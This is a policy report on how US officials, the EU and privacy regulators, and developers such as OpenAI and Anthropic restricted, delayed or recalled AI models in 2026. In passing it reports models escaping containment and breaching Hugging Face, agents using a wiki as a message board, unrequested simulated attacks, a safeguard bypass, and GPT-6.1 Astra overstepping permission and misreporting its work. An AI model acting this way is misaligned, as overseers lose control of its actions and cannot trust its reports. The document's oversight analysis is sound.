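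The secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the framework resolved OpenAI's complaint. The published order provides for joint selection of partners, which is weaker than the customer-by-customer approval that Altman described and the standing approval that CNBC's source expected. The framework could provide for either joint selection or some form of approval.

### Launches from August to December

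The senior official who spoke to Politico made the broadest claim about federal review after the framework was ready, saying that the policy of testing models before the British institute did applied to every new frontier model. Taken literally, that would include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's new models. The claim comes from one unnamed official and gives no information about how long any review took or whether it changed anything.

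Google acknowledged that the government had early access to Argon. The main evidence for a review of Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is that Anthropic promised earlier access after the recall. That promise makes a review likely, but it does not prove that one took place or that it affected the launch dates.

The British institute tested both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before release, but it is less clear whether the US government did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the November launch of GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's earlier decision to hold back GPT-6.1, but does not mention a federal review. A short news story could easily leave out a routine test, particularly one the government preferred to keep quiet.

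The case of GPT-6.2 suggests that governments are not behind every staggered release. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, OpenAI had limited its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted security teams because it considered general release too risky. Two weeks later it put models with comparable capabilities on open sale. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted about as long, but in this case OpenAI gave its own risk assessment as the reason for the restriction. Even on open sale, GPT-6.2 did not give every customer its full cyber abilities.

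### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord covers more kinds of danger than the June order, whose threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. But the companies do the monitoring themselves, and the law firm saw the accord as a move away from the order's system of government scrutiny.

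In December, officials and companies agreed on deadlines for the companies to set up their own oversight. The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. None of these commitments gives the government a say over a release or requires a company to hold back a model if its auditor objects. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

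An auditor could still have some influence, because a board that launched a model against a written warning would find that decision hard to defend if something went wrong. If the board held back a launch for that reason, the company would be restraining itself, and the public might never hear of it.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named with his preferred term for artificial intelligence, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It is to coordinate federal AI policy and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The published descriptions give it no power to approve or delay a model.

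Coordination could still affect launches. In June, Lutnick warned OpenAI that more agencies needed to sign off, even though the company had already shared its plans with senior officials. A body that brings those agencies together might settle such a question in one meeting. It might also give an intelligence official a quicker way to raise an objection with the departments that can act on it.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael showed the administration treating model safety as a national-security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. If he is right, outsiders may learn of future requests for a delay only if developers disclose them. OpenAI disclosed the GPT-5.6 request in its launch announcement, but none of the accord's published milestones requires companies to disclose such requests.

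## Releases that developers held back themselves in 2026

OpenAI said the White House had asked for the GPT-5.6 preview. In four other decisions in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic presented the restraint as their own choice. Two of these began as decisions to withhold a particular model from the public, and the other two mainly affected training and internal research.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected organisations, because it thought the model was too good at hacking for the safeguards then available. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, the company made wider access conditional on building better safeguards. In a later test, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows. That speed matters because many users take days or weeks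 to install a fix after a flaw becomes public.

The US government had some say over who got the model. It approved Anthropic's first list of partners and later distrusted at least one organisation the company added.

Reports from that spring also said that the White House objected to wider access in general, which would fit the dispute over the longer list. If the objection stopped an expansion that Anthropic had planned, then the government imposed that part of the restriction on who could use the model. The objection would not explain why Anthropic restricted the initial launch, for which the company gave its own reasons.

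Anthropic launched the public version, Fable 5, less than three months after the first announcement. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5. Anthropic was also planning a programme to give more vetted users access but had no clear timeline.

Anthropic chose to limit Mythos 5 in April, but by July, after the June order, it needed the government's cooperation to widen access. When Lutnick lifted the export controls, his letter described the model as confined to approved US organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

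Anthropic estimates that it likely lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. Amodei gave this estimate on X in October, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches.

### OpenAI's August pause and the limits on Astra

In July, two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source developers. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success.

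Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour. OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could execute code or reach the internet, then assessed tasks individually before letting them resume. When it announced the measures, a significant number of tasks involving GPT-6 Astra were still waiting for more secure systems.

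OpenAI gave two reasons, the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities. At that level, a model with suitable tools and access could find new vulnerabilities and attack secure systems without human help. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be that capable.

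Neither reason was a government request. Officials could have made one privately, but the breach is enough to explain the pause, because a company whose models have just broken into another firm's systems has good reason to stop and repair its own systems.

The pause did not lead to a long public delay. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the 7 August finding. Astra might have launched sooner without the higher security standards, which the company said had significantly delayed frontier research. OpenAI's expanded monitoring also added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

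After the launch, OpenAI still restricted Astra's cyber features with classifiers that limited what ordinary customers could do. Axios had reported a similar approach in June, in which the company gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

A government body helped evaluate Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, lists the British institute's tests of the model's alignment and of how well monitors could detect misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore had at least some of the institute's findings by launch day, but may not have had the supply-chain result that the institute published later that month. It is unclear whether these findings affected the limits on cyber features.

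### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it said it would not, because the model had failed to meet its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued projects without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between these faults and "laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 was more persistent than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work accurately.

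OpenAI withheld the model from the public but did not say whether it would keep testing it internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The company had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said more models were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while other outlets said that OpenAI had scrapped the release. OpenAI skipped this version and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers got their upgrade two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch.

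OpenAI attributed the delay to its own tests, but two public events may have added pressure. On the day of the announcement, the British institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unrequested attacks in a simulation. The institute had tested the earlier model, but the behaviour resembles the tendency to overstep instructions that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1. Beaumont reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, that the announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while companies faced new pressure to answer for misuse of their models. Neither event is evidence that officials asked OpenAI to hold the model back.

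In an incident separate from this decision, another OpenAI model that was supposed to train without internet access got around the restriction on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and some other work with its most capable models. According to Mint, OpenAI said the model in this incident was not GPT-6.1.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2's launch, the company's Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review such decisions. Both are part of OpenAI's own organisation.

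### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development, and news outlets disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) said that the company was postponing a release, while WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, said that it was postponing training.

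The six weeks apply to training. In his post announcing the essay, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reproduces, Amodei wrote that "we've delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the initial stage of building a model, well before it could go on sale. Amodei's essay also describes a pause in releases, which explains the confusion. Anthropic had taken three separate measures:

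- It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. This pause had no fixed length.
- It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

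Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay did not affect the Claude models already on sale.

Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic had not yet trained the next model, so it had no test of it to cite. However, Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Amodei cited weak classifiers as the reason for the pause in releases, saying they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required.

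He did not attribute any of the three measures to a government request, but the June order may still have influenced the pause in releases. That order followed a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose controls. Anthropic had a strong reason to avoid another launch with inadequate classifiers, even if no official warned it. Such influence would be an anticipated reaction, in which a company changes its plans because it expects an authority to object.

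Outsiders cannot easily check the training delay, because Anthropic set both the original date and the new one. Tech Trenches points out that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. The disclosure also means Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before the essay drew attention to it.

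Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI progress, thought this estimate was slightly low. The delay could therefore hurt Anthropic without changing the wider risk much. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its safety and security work was unsatisfactory in January.

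### Whether self-restraint can replace a regulator

Voluntary holds may reduce the number of releases that regulators refuse. GPT-6.1 is a plausible example. A regulator might well have forbidden its launch after seeing it exceed its authority and misreport its actions, but OpenAI withdrew it before any public body had to decide. A regulator might also have refused Mythos Preview if Anthropic had tried to sell it to everyone without stronger safeguards.

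The same decisions also show how much discretion the companies keep. Anthropic decided when its safeguards were good enough for Fable 5, and it will decide whether its security is good enough to start pretraining in January. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei himself wrote, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

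Self-restraint works only when a company shares the regulator's view of a model. Anthropic did not agree to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked in June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although the British institute could not confirm that a repair worked. A regulator might have been wrong to intervene in either case, but the holds of 2026 do not remove the need to decide who should settle such disagreements. It is also hard to predict from the holds how a developer that is less cautious or short of money would behave.

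### Proposals for a legal power to block

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among members of Congress. The bill would let a court stop a model only if the danger was extreme. Amodei's November essay proposed a broader power.

| | October draft bill | Amodei's November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who would decide | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
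| Test for blocking | A foreseeable, imminent danger that over 50 people will die or be badly hurt, or that damage will exceed $1 billion | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| What the order could stop | Release, deployment and internal use | Release, internal deployment and training |
| Who would examine models | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government agencies, or outside organisations they license |
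| Effect on state law | It would override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | States could set stricter rules in most areas |

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that, under the draft, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The related policy framework covers only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

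Amodei's proposal would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. An agency could extend that period. The rule would not keep the model from the public for that long. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the rule on its own models.

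The October threshold is high. Baker Botts notes that the leading companies had disclosed no incident that caused damage or deaths on that scale. The government could act before a disaster, but only by persuading a judge that one was imminent. A model like GPT-6.1, which overstepped its instructions in tests, would have been hard to stop under that threshold.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the requirement for a court order as protection against abuse of a substantial power. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he accepted that the threshold must not be so high that the government could never use the power when needed. He said Anthropic had taken the threshold from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

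The blogger thezvi replied that the government should be able to take a dangerous model offline first and argue in court afterwards, because a loss of control may be irreversible. He also objected that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. His first argument is persuasive for a model that might escape or help start an epidemic. But acting first can also do harm. In the Fable 5 recall, every customer lost the model for nearly three weeks over a bypass that looks minor on the public evidence. A temporary order with a court hearing within days would reduce that harm.

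The draft might not have prevented the June order. It would bar federal agencies outside the Commerce Department from suspending a model, but the bureau that runs export controls is part of that department. Cimino said the new power would not replace export controls or other national-security authorities. Developers could therefore face both a court process with a high threshold and an export order with no published safety standard.

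Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who had doubted the June order's legality, called the October draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That House bill, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

Lifland supported the broader power that Amodei requested in November. He expected disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he trusted companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. He liked the waiting period but wanted a longer one. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

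Other critics distrusted Anthropic's motives. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan conservative opinion column, argued that the rules would give power to auditors with financial and personal ties to the company. Evaluators' independence is a problem in the October draft, which would let developers pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

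Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required developers of the largest models to take part in Energy Department testing before deployment, with daily fines for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Eight states sued OpenAI, seeking a court order to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, thezvi reported.

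Congress had passed no AI law when Anthropic's draft became public in October. Trump dismissed calls to slow the technology as "negative forces", but the Democrats won the House in November, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said AI regulation would be a top priority.

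## The European Union's power to restrict a model

The European Union already has the kind of power that Congress was still debating in late 2026. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had sent developers several sets of questions, but it was not known to have formally evaluated a model, restricted one or fined anyone.

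### Duties without prior approval

A developer can release a general-purpose model in Europe without the Commission's permission. It must meet certain duties, and the Commission can check later whether it has. The duties began on 2 August 2025, according to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a Commission notice reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles.

Every developer must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also address the danger of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model among the harms the Commission has in mind. These developers must notify the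 Commission of such a model, but they do not have to wait for a reply before launching it. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay".

Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra all came out too late to qualify for that deadline.

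For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Commission's approach in that period as very cooperative. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers under the Act.

### From a question to a recall

Four articles of the Act set out the Commission's main powers. The European Commission publishes the official text of *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, and *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the fines in Article 101.

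| Article | What the Commission can do | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access | The information from Article 91 is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk. |
| 93 | Request steps to comply, risk reduction, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate". Risk reduction also requires an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. |
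| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the Act, withheld information or access, or ignored a measure, either intentionally or through negligence. |

The Commission would normally take these steps in order, but the Act does not always require it to. It can evaluate a model without first requesting documents if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before any of the first three steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If, during a dialogue about Article 93, the developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. The promise would then be a condition, much like the commitments in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

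Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can demand that a provider reduce a model's risks, but the clause on the harsher measures of restriction and recall does not mention one. Read literally, that clause would let the Commission recall a model it had never examined. A court would probably still want strong evidence that the recall was necessary, so an evaluation is likely to come first except in an emergency.

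Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures, but a developer that ignores such a request risks a fine, which could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The White House's request about GPT-5.6 carried no comparable penalty.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the European Commission order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission would need only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the developer had broken the Act.

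This is the closest EU law comes to a refusal before release, though it is much narrower than a licensing system. The Commission would have to learn of a launch in time and identify a probable breach. A developer about to release a dangerous model with poor safeguards might well be in breach of its duty to reduce risks, but a dangerous ability alone would not be enough. The developer could also challenge the rule in court. The Act authorised the Commission to write procedures for evaluations and fines, and a judge might decide that the power to stop a launch is more than a procedure.

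The same regulation gives European evaluators a legal right to the access that the British and American institutes get only by agreement. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The developer also has to remove technical constraints that would seriously hinder the evaluation. These could include the model's trained refusals, which testers prefer to work without.

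### The requests of August and November 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported on the requests by 26 August.

Some of the requests concerned safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose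 a fine.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August, but she said the requests did not cover every developer because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. In October she told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Meanwhile, the Commission had begun to talk publicly about recalls. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report. When a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents at a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen reports. Regnier did not threaten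 to use these powers against any particular model.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays the Euronews story, reports that the AI Office had asked both companies for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. "Investigating" probably meant only these requests, because Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), published almost four weeks later.

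By then the companies had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was analysing their replies. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which happened in Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

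Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Late or incomplete reporting may be the easiest breach for the Commission to prove, because showing what a company knew and when is simpler than showing that a model poses a systemic risk.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups and signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urge EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. As of early December, none of these steps was publicly known to have been taken.

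The absence of a fine after four months is weak evidence of the Commission's intentions. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the date of the conduct to impose a fine. It has also been willing to punish large American companies under other laws. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

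The absence of an emergency order is slightly more informative, because the Commission could have issued one quickly. Officials may have thought that no incident was urgent enough, or that they lacked the evidence or legal grounds.

The Act lets a company sell a model with dangerous abilities if the company keeps the risks under control. Virkkunen's own view is stricter. She told dpa that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she added that such warnings could be part of the companies' marketing.

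### Models that escape during testing

The incidents behind the November questions expose a gap in the Commission's powers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and some legal experts say the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports both positions and says the official's broad reading could lead to a court case.

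The experts' objection is serious because a developer that loses control of a model has not chosen to offer it to anyone. The objection matters less once the developer launches the model, because the Commission can then treat an earlier escape as evidence of how well the company manages risk. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released, would be the hardest for the Commission to regulate.

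Even if the official is right, recalling a model from the European market would not stop it from escaping a test environment in California. Binding commitments on test security would address this kind of danger more directly, and the threat of a fine could persuade a company to offer them.

### European access to Mythos and Astra

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Cornelißen does not link the agency's access to an Article 92 request. The tests therefore do not show whether the AI Office has examined either model or the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

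ENISA was also working with an older Anthropic model, because Anthropic had kept the newer Mythos 5.1 within the United States. The Commission's right to demand access might not have helped, because the Act's duties apply to developers that offer their models in the EU.

In September the Commission was still building secure environments so that it could test advanced models itself, etailment reported, citing Heise. It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about the project. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler. The right to demand a model's weights is of limited use to a regulator that can't store them securely, because a thief who copied them from a European server could run the model without its safeguards.

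### Models withheld from Europe

Europeans went without some frontier models in 2026. In two prominent cases, the June recall and the restriction of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, the US government appears to have been responsible rather than the EU. Privacy authorities have delayed other launches in Europe, but they did so under data-protection law.

Showing that the AI Act kept a model out of Europe would require a named model, a European launch that the developer postponed or cancelled, and a statement from the developer that the Act was the reason. General warnings that the Act will drive developers away are much weaker evidence, because companies that want a lighter law have an incentive to make them. Cornelißen advises project managers to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate business risk, but calls a recall unlikely. This advice is sensible for a firm that depends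 on one model, but it is not evidence that a developer has withheld a model from the EU.

A developer could also leave Europe out of a launch without explaining why. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

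## Privacy and online-safety regulators that did stop AI services

European privacy authorities were stopping AI services more than three years before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act. They used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority ban a company from handling people's personal data. A chatbot cannot answer a user without handling that user's data, so such a ban in effect shuts the service down. Authorities in South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia later acted against other chatbots under their own laws.

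These authorities objected to how companies collected data, how they checked users' ages or, in the case of xAI's Grok, what pictures the chatbot made. None of them relied on a test of dangerous capabilities. Most of the measures applied to a service in one country or region, not to the underlying model.

| Service and place | What the authority did | Main ground | Length of the interruption | What preceded the launch or return |
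|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Urgent order | Training data, privacy notices, accuracy and age checks | Four weeks | OpenAI reported meeting seven of nine demands |
| Bard, EU, 2023 | Questions before launch | Missing privacy documents | About four weeks | Clearer notices and more user controls |
| Meta AI, EU, 2024 | Request to pause training | Training on users' public posts | About nine months | Meta launched without training on those posts |
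| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Urgent order | Inadequate answers about personal data | No known end | None known |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Recommendation to suspend the app | Privacy failings, including transfers of data abroad | About ten weeks, for new downloads | A revised privacy policy and other corrections |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Network block | Sexualised images of real people | About three weeks | Written commitments from X |
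| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Network block | Sexualised images of real people | 12 days | Extra safeguards on images |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses and partial payment-card details. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after seeing press reports, and on 30 March its president signed an urgent order against the company.

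The leak prompted the investigation, but the order rested on wider failings. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, summarise four findings:

- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting and using their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
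- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum age of 13.

The Garante used Article 58 of the GDPR, which allows an authority to limit or ban the handling of personal data. The order covered the data of people in Italy and took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate.

OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, and its executives spoke to the Garante's commissioners by video two days later. On 11 April the authority agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven demands by the end of the month, and it set later deadlines for two more. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists all nine demands, and its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records OpenAI's response to each.

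| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|
| 1. Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | Published a privacy policy that covers training |
| 2. Let people object to the use of data obtained from third parties | Provided a form for objections and erasure requests |
| 3. Let people correct false information about them, or erase it if correction is technically impossible | Continued to research correction, and took requests by email or through the form |
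| 4. Show users the privacy notice before they register or return | Added links to the home, login and registration pages, and a window for existing users |
| 5. Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and use consent or "legitimate interest" | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. Let users opt out of training on their data | Provided an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask users' ages and keep out minors | Refused users who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
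| 8. Submit a plan for age verification by 31 May and start it by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, to check ages from identity documents or selfies |
| 9. Run a public information campaign by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without that agreement |

Legitimate interest lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Under the fifth demand, OpenAI could therefore keep training on users' conversations as long as it let them opt out.

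OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023) reported. The authority had won real changes in four weeks, but it let the service return with two of the harder problems unsolved. A child could get past the new age check by typing a false date of birth, and OpenAI had no reliable way to correct what ChatGPT said about a person.

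None of the nine demands limited what GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, could do. People outside Italy could use both models throughout the dispute.

### The €15 million fine and the Rome court

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The decision was dated 2 November and divided the fine into three parts:

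- €9 million for failings over the legal basis for training, privacy notices and age checks
- €5.68 million for failing to run the information campaign properly
- €320,000 for not notifying the Garante of the March 2023 leak

More than a third of the fine therefore concerned a promise tied to the service's return. The full fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide 2023 turnover. The Garante also ordered a new six-month information campaign on television, radio and the internet and in newspapers.

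OpenAI challenged the decision. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision because the wrong authority had made it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

Under the GDPR, a company deals mainly with the privacy authority of the EU country where it has its main or only EU office. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT launched, so each national authority could act within its own territory. On 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was under way, Ireland's authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge replied that an unfinished case has to move to the new lead authority whatever kind of violation it concerns, because otherwise a court would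 have to study the violations before it could decide which authority was in charge.

The Tribunale di Roma did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, and it did not annul the 2023 order that had led OpenAI to block ChatGPT. It noted that a national authority can still take urgent provisional measures even if another country's authority leads the case. Italy could therefore probably stop a chatbot again for a short time, but Ireland would normally make the lasting decision.

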